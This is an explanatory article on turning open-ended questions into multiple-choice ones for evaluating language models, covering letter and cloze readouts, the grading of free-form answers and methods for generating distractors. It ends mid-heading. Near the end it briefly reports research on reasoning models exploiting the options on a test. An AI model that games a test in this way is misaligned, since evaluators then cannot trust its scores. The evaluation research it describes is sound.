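# Turning open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones to evaluate language models, and the biases this brings

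## Question-answering benchmarks and how a model sits them

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Researchers rely heavily on question-answering benchmarks to test a model's knowledge and to compare models. Each benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded correct answers, which anyone can put to any model. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly.

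The questions come in two formats. In the free-form format, the model answers in its own words, and a grader compares the response with the reference answer, which is the answer the dataset records as correct. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from a short list of options. A program can mark a choice far more easily than a sentence, so evaluators often convert free-form questions into multiple-choice ones by adding options. This changes the task, and scores can then depend on details as small as the order of the options.

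Suppose an open-ended question is "Which material makes up most of Earth's core?" and its reference answer is "iron". To make it multiple-choice, an evaluator adds three wrong answers, such as basalt, magma and quartz, and puts a letter in front of each of the four options. The correct option, iron, is called the key, and the other three are called distractors. The letters show only each option's place in the list.

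### Where the format came from

The Kansas educator Frederick Kelly published some of the first multiple-choice questions in 1915, in his Kansas Silent Reading Test. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace the format to his complaints that teachers' marks were unreliable and that exams took too long to give and mark. So Kelly let pupils select an answer instead of composing one. In *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, Davidson dates the test to 1914 and quotes an item that asked pupils to draw a line around the useful farm animal among cow, tiger, rat and wolf. A pupil who underlined "cow" instead got no credit. The US Army then used the format in the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for recruits in the First World War. By the organisers' own count, the programme examined 1,726,966 men.

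Kelly's reasons for using multiple choice apply almost unchanged to language models. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, which became the standard test of general knowledge for these models. They knew of proposals to test models on free writing, but chose multiple choice because generated text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric. Human exams also gave them a large stock of ready-made questions, which students collected from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, want the format reformed, but also attribute its popularity to its simplicity and its similarity to human testing. Gu, Tafjord and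 colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running such evaluations, add a reason that doesn't apply in schools, which is that multiple choice gives more useful signals than tasks like coding or mathematical reasoning when a model is small or still early in its training.

### From next tokens to an answer

A language model receives a string of text, the prompt, which software has cut into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters). For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that this token comes next. To produce a whole answer, the software picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn with some randomness, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. An evaluator can therefore use either the probabilities or the generated text, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM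 Leaderboard?* explains.

In the layout that Gu and colleagues recommend, the question about Earth's core reaches the model like this:

```
Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

The prompt ends with "Answer:", so a letter is the natural continuation. Each letter in the list of options has a space before it because most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. The extra space makes the "B" in the list the same token as the "B" in the answer.

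### Three readouts

The evaluator still needs a readout, a rule that turns the model's probabilities or its text into a chosen option. Two common readouts use probabilities, and the invented numbers below show how each scores the question.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the option's text | Log of the text's probability | Log divided by number of characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
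| A. basalt | 0.05 | 0.010 | −4.61 | −0.77 |
| B. iron | 0.52 | 0.100 | −2.30 | −0.58 |
| C. magma | 0.21 | 0.080 | −2.53 | −0.51 |
| D. quartz | 0.02 | 0.001 | −6.91 | −1.15 |

The letter readout compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and picks the most probable letter. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 on MMLU this way. In the table, B has the highest probability of the four, 0.52, so the model gets the point. The four probabilities add up to only 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is on other tokens, such as "The" or "Iron", which the rule ignores even if one of them is more probable than any of the letters. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most likely next word is "Zygote" but which still earns the point because the correct letter ranks first among the four.

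In the cloze readout the model never sees the list. The prompt holds the question alone, and the evaluator computes how probable each option's text is as a continuation, one option at a time. For an option *a* made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, following a question *q*, that means multiplying:

P(a | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

An option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which can exceed one, so long options tend to have low probabilities. To correct for this, evaluators commonly divide the logarithm of the option's probability by its number of tokens or characters. They can also compute ln[P(a | q) / P(a | u)], where *a* is the option, *q* is the question, and *u* is a bare "Answer:" with no question before it. This measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

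These corrections can change the answer. In the table, "iron" scores higher than "magma" on the plain logarithm (−2.30 against −2.53) but lower after division by the number of characters (−0.58 against −0.51), because "magma" is one character longer. Gu and colleagues compared four rules on 15 models and then set one rule for each benchmark, since no single rule was best on all of them.

The cloze readout dates from the evaluation of GPT-3 in 2020, when its developers found that the model did much better at completing a text than at naming a letter. It has limits that no correction removes. An option such as "none of the above" means nothing if the model can't see the other options. Robinson and Wingate, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), add that the method's scores mix how likely a phrase is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary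 language, and that scoring every option separately takes a lot of computation.

Which readout gives the higher score depends on the questions. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models with both. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze. The researchers think this is probably because training prepares a model to continue text, whereas a "which of the following" question needs all its options shown. Both readouts remain common, according to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026).

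The third method doesn't need probabilities, because the model writes a response and a program extracts a letter from it. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, moved Stanford's MMLU leaderboard to this method because many companies' interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not provide token probabilities. Claude 3 replied in full sentences, so they had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter.

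When a model writes a longer response, a program has to search the text for the chosen option. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a harder successor to MMLU, uses a program that looks first for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If both searches fail, the program picks an option at random. If the model responds to the sample question with "The core is mostly iron with some nickel, so the answer is (B)", the program finds B and awards the point. If the model writes only "It is iron", the program finds no letter, and on a four-option question the model has a one-in-four chance of getting credit for a correct response.

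Two teams can thus report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Hugging Face ran LLaMA 65B, a model from 2023, through three versions of MMLU. The model scored 63.7% when the program read a generated letter, 63.6% when it compared the probabilities of the letters, and 48.8% when it compared the probabilities of whole lines, each containing a letter and its option text. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring method may not account for the entire gap.

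### Prompting terms

In direct answering, the model gives its choice without writing out any working. In chain-of-thought prompting, the evaluator asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to work through such steps without being prompted; OpenAI's o1-preview was an early example. The evaluator can also put solved questions, called few-shot examples, in the prompt before the real question to show the model what kind of answer to give. MMLU evaluations typically use five examples, and a prompt with none is called "zero-shot".

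These choices affect both the score and how evaluators read the model's answer. Wang and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro by 19%, while most models did better on the original MMLU when they answered directly. When a model writes several paragraphs before choosing an option, the probability of a letter straight after the question is a poor predictor of its final choice, so evaluators of reasoning models usually extract the letter from the text.

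### The benchmarks that recur

Six benchmarks appear often in research on answer formats. Three are multiple-choice, two are free-form, and TruthfulQA comes in both formats.

- MMLU, from 2020, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- MMLU-Pro, from 2024, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Its makers dropped MMLU questions that were too easy or faulty, added harder ones and raised the number of options to as many as ten.
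- GPQA Diamond is a selection from GPQA, which *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes as 448 multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* covers the 198 hardest. Experts with PhDs get 65% of these right and skilled non-experts with web access 34%, while the best model on its list, GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) no longer tests new models on it, because scores have reached the ceiling.
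- MATH consists of 12,500 free-form problems from high-school competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, had models put the final answer in a marked box, so that a program could compare it with the reference answer after evening out differences in notation.
- TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. The main task is free-form. The multiple-choice version uses a form of cloze scoring, in which the score for a question is the share of probability that falls on the true reference answers.
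- SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, have a second language model compare each free-form response with the reference answer and grade it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong reference answers.

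## Why free-form answers are hard to grade automatically

A free-form question usually has many correct answers, but the dataset usually records only one. For example, the reference answer to "What causes the seasons on Earth?" might be "the tilt of Earth's rotation axis". A model would also be correct if it wrote "Earth's axial tilt", "the planet leans as it circles the Sun", or a paragraph about sunlight and hemispheres.

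Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put the problem formally. Call the question Q, the model's response R and the set of all correct answers to the question A_Q. The grader then has to decide whether

R ∈ A_Q

that is, whether the response belongs to the set. For most questions nobody can write out the whole set, because there are too many ways to phrase an answer. The dataset gives the grader one member of it, the reference answer *a*, or at best a handful. A program can easily check whether R looks like *a*, but that is a different test. A response can belong to the set and look nothing like *a*, or look very much like *a* and be wrong. The reference itself may also be mistaken, in which case *a* isn't in the set at all.

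The problem is less severe in mathematics, since a program can often work out that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Multiple-choice questions avoid it by accepting only one output, the key.

### Exact match and token F1

For years researchers graded free-form answers by comparing strings of text. The field relied almost entirely on two measures when Bulian, Buck and colleagues reviewed the practice in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022).

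Exact match scores a response 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Before comparing them, the program usually lowercases the text and removes punctuation and articles ("a", "an", "the"). All the alternative answers about the seasons score 0.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the response's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the response. F1 is their harmonic mean:

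F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers "the tilt of Earth's orbit". This is wrong, because it is the rotation axis that matters. Without articles, the response has four words (tilt, of, Earth's, orbit) and the reference has five (tilt, of, Earth's, rotation, axis). They share three, so precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

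"The planet leans as it circles the Sun" shares no words with the reference and gets 0. The table adds two more correct responses.

| Response | Right? | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's axial tilt | yes | 0 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.50 |
| Earth's rotation axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year | yes | 0 | 3/15 | 3/5 | 0.30 |
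| the planet leans as it circles the Sun | yes | 0 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |
| the tilt of Earth's orbit | no | 0 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0.67 |

The wrong answer has the highest F1, so any pass mark that accepts the right answers also accepts it. The most informative response scores low because every extra word lowers its precision.

Bulian and colleagues found the same failures in real data from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. One question asks how two classes of computational problem, NP and co-NP, are commonly believed to be related. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The response "P is not equal to NP" answers a different question, but its F1 is 0.84. "Napoleon" has an F1 of 0 against the reference "Napoleon's", as does "0.5–1.4 m" against "50–140 cm".

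### What human regrading found

Bulian and colleagues measured how often string matching goes wrong by collecting more than 23,000 human ratings of SQuAD answers that did not exactly match a reference. The raters saw the question, the passage and both answers, and judged whether the new answer conveyed at least as much relevant information as the reference without adding anything misleading or superfluous. They decided that it did in 55% of the pairs.

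The error was much larger for language models, which write whole sentences, than for SQuAD systems, which pick short phrases out of a passage and so stay close to the reference. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, regraded the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a popular benchmark of factual questions. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled their disagreements. The accuracy of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, rose from 12.6% under exact match to 71.4% under human grading.

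With 64 solved examples in its prompt, InstructGPT scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% when people graded its answers, which moved it from eleventh place to first. Exact match showed a gap of 21 points between InstructGPT with and without examples, while human grading showed a gap of about 4. The examples probably taught the model to answer in the short style of the references more than they taught it facts.

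String matching distorts model rankings more on some datasets than on others. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared string matching with human grading for five models on two benchmarks. All five models ranked differently under the two methods on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, but the order was identical on TriviaQA.

### Six sources of difficulty

Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as the reference answer but used different words, or more or fewer of them, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar".

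Another 15.0% differed in level of detail. For example, "When was the 50th star added to the United States flag?" has the answers "1960" and "July 4, 1960". Both fit the question, so a grader has to guess how much precision the person asking would need.

List-style questions, which have several correct answers, made up 20.6%. One question asked for a government monopoly in the United States. The US Postal Service is a good example, but it wasn't among the reference answers. Such answers are harder to handle than paraphrases. A grader that understands English can see that two phrasings mean the same thing, but to accept an unrelated answer that isn't in the reference, it has to know already that the answer is correct or look it up.

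Responses that are partly right or that hedge are also hard to grade. A model might attribute the seasons to "the tilt of the axis and the changing distance from the Sun", which combines the reference answer with a common misconception. Or it might say the cause is one or the other without choosing. Someone has to decide how much credit such answers get before a program can grade them, and reasonable people will disagree about this.

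Reference answers can also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give the example of a 2023 benchmark that still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that answers "India" loses the point. They examined time-sensitive questions in five well-known benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these questions were outdated, depending on the benchmark. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer and lost the point on 17% to 24% of these questions. These figures are approximate because the researchers' automatic search for current facts was right only about 90% of the time.

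Finally, the grading program may find no answer in the model's output. In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran open models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found that the grading program had failed to read many of the answers it marked wrong. The models had repeated themselves meaninglessly, had not marked the final answer in the required way, or had written code instead of solving the problem. The researchers therefore converted the benchmark to multiple choice.

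Larger models generally make fewer formatting errors, but there are exceptions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. Llama-3 70B got the format wrong on more than 60% of free-form maths problems, which lowered its measured accuracy by 29 points. Formatting errors can also affect multiple-choice scores when a program has to extract the choice from generated text. On those tasks, strict matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's rank among the 36 models by about 18 places.

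### Asking a language model to grade

A language model can recognise a paraphrase, so an evaluator could give a model the question and the response and ask whether the response is right. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. Without a reference answer, the grader has to work out for itself whether R is in A_Q. This is easy for the question about the seasons, but on a graduate physics problem the grader may be no better at the problem than the model it is grading.

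Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that a model judge can agree well with human graders overall and still do poorly on the questions it can't answer itself. Easy questions dominate the average, which hides the judge's failures on the hard ones, where an evaluator most needs help.

Judges also err mostly by being too lenient. Chandak and colleagues tested strong judges, including DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on free-form versions of questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. In more than 80% of the judges' errors, the judge accepted a response that people had marked wrong. Grading with a judge that has no reference answer therefore tends to overstate a model's performance, whereas string matching understates it.

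A reference answer helps the judge a great deal when a question has only one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this on such questions from HaluEval QA, a dataset of correct and made-up answers. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with neither a reference nor a source text, 0.852 with the source text and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the gain from 0.852 to 0.919 arises because the correct answers in this dataset repeat the reference, which makes them easy to accept. On wrong answers, which give a fairer comparison, the judge caught 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the source text.

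The quality of the reference answer can matter more than the quality of the model judging against it. Krumdick and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, better references than the machine-written ones they gave GPT-4o, and the small model agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4o did.

### How SimpleQA narrowed the problem

For SimpleQA (2024), Wei and colleagues made grading easier by including only questions whose set of correct answers is close to a single short answer, rather than by building a better grader for all questions.

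The benchmark's rules for writing questions address several of these difficulties. A question must specify how detailed the answer should be, so its writer must ask "which city" or "which company" rather than "where", and "what year" rather than "when". The answer must not change over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series has to name the season. The writer supplies a web page that supports the answer. A second person then answers the question independently, and the question is kept only if the two answers agree. About 82% of the resulting answers are dates, people, numbers or places, which offer few ways to paraphrase.

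After a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, the researchers looked into the disagreements and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was flawed. One flawed question asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car had been shown there in two different years.

The seasons question would fit badly in SimpleQA because people can explain a cause in many ways. The design therefore limits which questions the benchmark can include. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short factual answers also does well on long answers with many facts.

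The table defines the three grades that SimpleQA's language-model grader can give, with the seasons question as an illustration.

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. Only the meaning counts. | "It's because Earth's axis of rotation is tilted." |
| Incorrect | The response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. | "I think it's the distance from the Sun, but I'm not sure." |
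| Not attempted | The response does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it. | "I don't know." |

The third grade separates declining to answer from giving a false answer, but how many points each deserves is a separate decision. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two.

A random sample contains few awkward cases, so Haas and colleagues searched for them when they revised the benchmark in 2025. They had the grader mark each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Its grades were inconsistent for correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist, and soft refusals.

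The grading of numbers needed the biggest change. The original instructions required a match to the last significant figure, so a response that put the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 at 2,111,532 was incorrect because the reference was 2,111,578. In the revised version, the reference includes an acceptable range, here from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, but small counts still have to be exact. Hedging is also treated differently. Under the old instructions, a response that listed several candidates without choosing one was incorrect. Under the new ones it counts as not attempted, and a response that lists candidates but settles on one is graded on its final choice.

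Haas and colleagues also dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. That share is well above the original estimate of 3%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Earlier steps of the revision had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and models are likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is faulty.

### What can still go wrong with a reference

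Grading against a reference answer, which Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, has since become far more reliable, and recent models agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Human graders still disagree on some answers. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports that their average agreement is 0.801 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

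In *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024) warn that a grader may accept a response merely because it shares keywords with the reference, as "the tilt of Earth's orbit" does. Their grading prompt therefore allows extra information only if it doesn't conflict with the true answer.

Most of the remaining errors come from the reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders with only the reference misjudged 71 of 624 answers. They were too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66, mostly because the reference answers were incomplete. An evaluator can therefore trust a "correct" from such a grader more than an "incorrect". Retrieved facts helped with 26 answers that had been labelled wrong based on the references but that people had judged factually correct. Graders with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while graders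 with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

A grader may also fail to follow the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and asked 13 models to grade responses strictly against them. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected responses that plainly matched the false reference, apparently because they conflicted with what it had learned in training. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on each of the four datasets. If a reference is out of date, a grader that overrides it may well give a fairer mark, but the score then depends on which model does the grading.

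*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference answer helps grading when it gives the only acceptable answer, but hurts when it is one of many. If a question has few enough correct answers, the dataset can list them all. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model that graded multi-answer questions against the full set of correct answers agreed with a human annotator 99.3% of the time.

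## How a free-form question becomes a multiple-choice one

The quickest way to get distractors for a free-form question is to ask a language model for them in a single prompt. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) converted sets of spoken questions by giving a model each question with its answer and asking for three plausible distractors. But a distractor written this way can also be correct, or too implausible for anyone to choose, so a careful conversion takes more steps.

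### The steps

An evaluator first checks that the question has one defensible answer. "What causes the seasons on Earth?" passes because the many correct responses all describe the same cause. A request to name a government monopoly in the United States fails because one monopoly could be the key and another a distractor. When Zhang and colleagues converted MATH, they dropped problems whose recorded answer was empty or contained more than one answer. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* kept questions with several correct answers and used the first as the key, which works only if none of the others is used as a distractor.

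The reference answer then becomes the key, here "the tilt of Earth's rotation axis". Any error in the reference carries over to the key.

Next the evaluator needs distractors. Suppose a first attempt produces four candidates:

- the changing distance between Earth and the Sun
- the speed of Earth's rotation
- the brightness of the Sun's surface
- the angle at which sunlight reaches each hemisphere

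Someone has to check whether any of these is also correct. The last one is, because the tilt produces seasons by changing that angle. A model could reasonably choose either option, so the evaluator should discard the last one.

Mistakes of this kind are common in published benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to check questions against 19 rules that educators follow when they write exams. One rule is that a question must have only one right answer. The checkers flagged violations of this rule in 10% of the MMLU questions they examined and in 22% of those from MMLU-Pro, for which a language model had written extra distractors. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the distractors, "does not change", means the same thing. The checkers agree only moderately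 with human annotators, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The evaluator then matches the options in length and style. In the seasons question, every option can be a short noun phrase that begins with "the". If the key were instead a full sentence about hemispheres and sunlight and the distractors were three words each, a model could pick the key for its length. Such clues can reveal the answer even when the model can't see the question.

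After that, a program shuffles the options, because a converter that always writes the correct answer first would make A right every time. Under the exam-writing rules in *BenchMarker*, numerical options should also be sorted, so an evaluator who follows that rule can't shuffle them.

Last, the evaluator chooses a prompt and a readout. With the layout from the first section, the finished question looks like this:

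```
Question: What causes the seasons on Earth?
 A. the distance of Earth from the Sun
 B. the speed of Earth's rotation
 C. the tilt of Earth's rotation axis
 D. the brightness of the Sun's surface
Answer:
```

Reading the model's answer from its immediate choice of letter works well when a question needs no intermediate steps. On a maths problem, this changes the task a great deal, because the model has to choose before it has worked anything out.

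### Three ways to obtain distractors

Producing good distractors is the hardest part of converting a question. Researchers have tried collecting them from models' real mistakes, having several copies of a model write and check them, and training a model to generate them.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) built GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, using models' own mistakes as the wrong options. They had run 60 open models on the free-form problems, which gave them more than ten different wrong answers to each test problem. For each four-option question, they drew three of these at random. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The correct answer for her daily earnings in dollars is 18, and the wrong options are 22, 64 and 12.

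Distractors taken from real mistakes aren't always plausible. Another problem, about how many hair clips a girl sold, has the key 72 and the distractor 30040. Still, real mistakes worked better than invented numbers. When the researchers instead drew distractors at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 times the key, the correlation between models' multiple-choice and free-form scores fell from 0.859 to 0.705. Scores were stable with both kinds of distractor. A model's score typically varied by about one percentage point across ten versions of the test, with distractors and order redrawn each time.

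GSM-MC was also much faster to run. On the same machine, testing Qwen1.5-32B took 7 hours on the free-form problems and 13 minutes on the multiple-choice ones. Most of the saving came from reading off the model's choice of letter instead of having it write out a solution. The best of the 60 models, LLaMA-3 70B Instruct, got just 61.1% of these school problems right.

The method needs questions with short, unique answers. For two programming benchmarks, the options would have been whole programs, so the researchers changed the task and asked models to predict what a given program outputs. The method also needs models that make mistakes. Few current models would get the seasons question wrong, so an evaluator would probably have to collect wrong answers from old or very small models.

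**Several writers and a checker.** Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, introduced AutoConverter, which converts questions about images. It uses GPT-4o in several roles:

1. Five proposers each write distractors based on one type of error, such as misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image or reasoning badly.
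2. A reviewer comments on each distractor, and the proposers revise their work.
3. A selector picks the three hardest distractors.
4. A checker rates from 1 to 5 how likely it is that the question has only one correct answer.
5. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, for up to three rounds.

One geometry question asks for the radius of a circle whose diameter is the longest side of a right triangle with other sides of 8 and 15 inches. The diameter is 17 inches, so the correct answer is 8.5. AutoConverter's distractors include 17, which a solver would get by confusing the radius with the diameter, and 9.5, which a solver would get by halving 17 incorrectly.

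The researchers tested AutoConverter on MMMU, a set of exam and textbook questions with images, by replacing the human-written distractors. Four models averaged 41.8% accuracy with the human distractors, 46.0% with distractors from a single prompt and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. Removing the refiner lowered average accuracy further, to 37.8%, but also lowered the checker's mean rating from 4.69 to 4.28. Some of that drop in accuracy probably came from distractors that were actually correct, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these flawed questions from hard ones.

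Questions that AutoConverter rated higher were more often correct. Six doctoral students reviewed 2,400 of the 9,450 questions it had converted from 20 datasets, including every question rated below 5. They judged 95% of the questions rated 5 to be correct, 84% of those rated 4, 63% of those rated 3, and 51% of those rated 2 or 1. They traced 59% of the faults to the original reference answers, so better distractors would not have fixed them.

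Zhang, Su and colleagues removed the faulty questions the students had found, which left 9,018. But about 7,050 of the questions rated 5 went unreviewed. If 5% of those are faulty too, the finished benchmark still contains around 350 faulty questions.

Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 99,800 existing multiple-choice questions to write distractors when given a question and its key. A program then checks that there are three different distractors and that none matches the key. If a list fails, the model writes another. A distractor that is also correct but worded differently from the key can still pass.

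To test the generator, they replaced every distractor in MMLU but kept the share of correct answers at each letter unchanged, so that a model's preference for a letter would affect both versions alike. They then ran 21 models on both versions, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Both versions ranked these 42 set-ups in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. Accuracy was about 5 points lower on average with the new distractors.

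The high correlations are less impressive because the models differed so much in ability. Their scores on the original test ranged from no better than guessing to about 80%, and almost any sensible set of distractors would keep such different models in the same order. Closely matched models did change order, by up to seven places within one subject area, although these shifts were within the margin of error.

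Human raters also scored D-GEN's distractors from 1 to 5 on 700 questions from seven kinds of task. Distractors for maths questions scored a perfect 5.00 for being clearly incorrect, but those for commonsense reasoning scored only 3.76. In one question, the task is to pick a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do her assignment. The key is "She made up an excuse", and the distractors include "She got in trouble", which is at least as plausible. Training barely helped with this problem, since the same Llama model scored 3.63 without it. It did much more to make distractors tempting, raising the score for reading comprehension from 3.33 to 4.42.

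Most of the weak distractors in commonsense reasoning were for questions about cause and effect. The seasons question asks for a cause, so a person should read the distractors D-GEN writes for it.

| | GSM-MC (2024) | AutoConverter (2025) | D-GEN (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of distractors | Wrong answers from 60 models | GPT-4o as proposers, reviewer and selector | Llama 3.3 70B trained on 99,800 questions |
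| Automatic check | Answer is readable and differs from the key | GPT-4o rates each question and rewrites weak ones | Three different distractors, none matching the key |
| Main result | Closer to free-form scores than random numbers (0.859 against 0.705) | As hard as human distractors (40.7% against 41.8%) | Nearly the same model ranking as human distractors (0.99) |
| Main weakness | Needs short answers and models that fail | About 5% of top-rated questions are faulty | Writes true distractors on cause-and-effect questions |

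Of the three methods, only AutoConverter checks whether a distractor might be true, so it suits the seasons question best. A simpler method is enough for arithmetic, because a program can confirm that two numbers differ.

Using a different language model may not add much variety. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors from different models resemble one another but not the ones people write. Models are also unreliable at repairing faulty questions. Balepur and colleagues gave three models questions from TruthfulQA and a list of each question's writing errors. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but the models introduced new errors into more than half of the questions.

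### From all possible texts to k options

In the free-form format, a model can respond with any text. After conversion, it receives the question with the key *a* and the distractors w₁ to wₙ, and its response R must be one of these k = n + 1 options. Chandak and colleagues describe this change as reducing A_Q, the set of correct answers, to a single member. The grader then checks whether R = *a* instead of whether R ∈ A_Q, so a program can grade the response by comparing the chosen letter with the recorded one.

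But the multiple-choice version is also a different task, because the model only has to tell the right answer from three wrong ones instead of producing it. A model that would not have produced axial tilt as an answer may still recognise it on the list, or may use facts about the Sun to rule out the other options.

The list also limits which mistakes a model can make, so an evaluator learns only about errors that the distractors cover. Suppose a model would have answered that shifting ocean currents cause the seasons. No option mentions ocean currents, so the model has to choose something else, and it may well choose the correct answer.

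The options can also alert the model to a mistake when its answer isn't among them. In the problem about Janet's ducks, a model might leave out the three eggs she eats and calculate (16 − 4) × 2 = 24. It would be marked wrong in the free-form version, but if the options are 22, 64, 18 and 12, it can look for the error and try again. This helps only if the model can write out its working after reading the options.

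When given options, a model could pick the number nearest to its own answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, looked at questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. The models picked the option closest to their own answer in only about 23% of these cases, so most of the gain came from something else.

Another of their experiments suggests that the presence of the key matters. An ordinary multiple-choice test always includes it, so a model never has to notice that every option is wrong. In this experiment, models first answered in their own words and then saw the options. On a quarter of the four-option questions, the researchers had replaced the key with a statement that no other option was correct. Most models scored 2 to 15 percentage points lower than when the key was always present. When the key was missing,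 the 70B version of DeepSeek R1 recognised this only 58% of the time and otherwise chose a distractor.

### Chance level and the know-or-guess model

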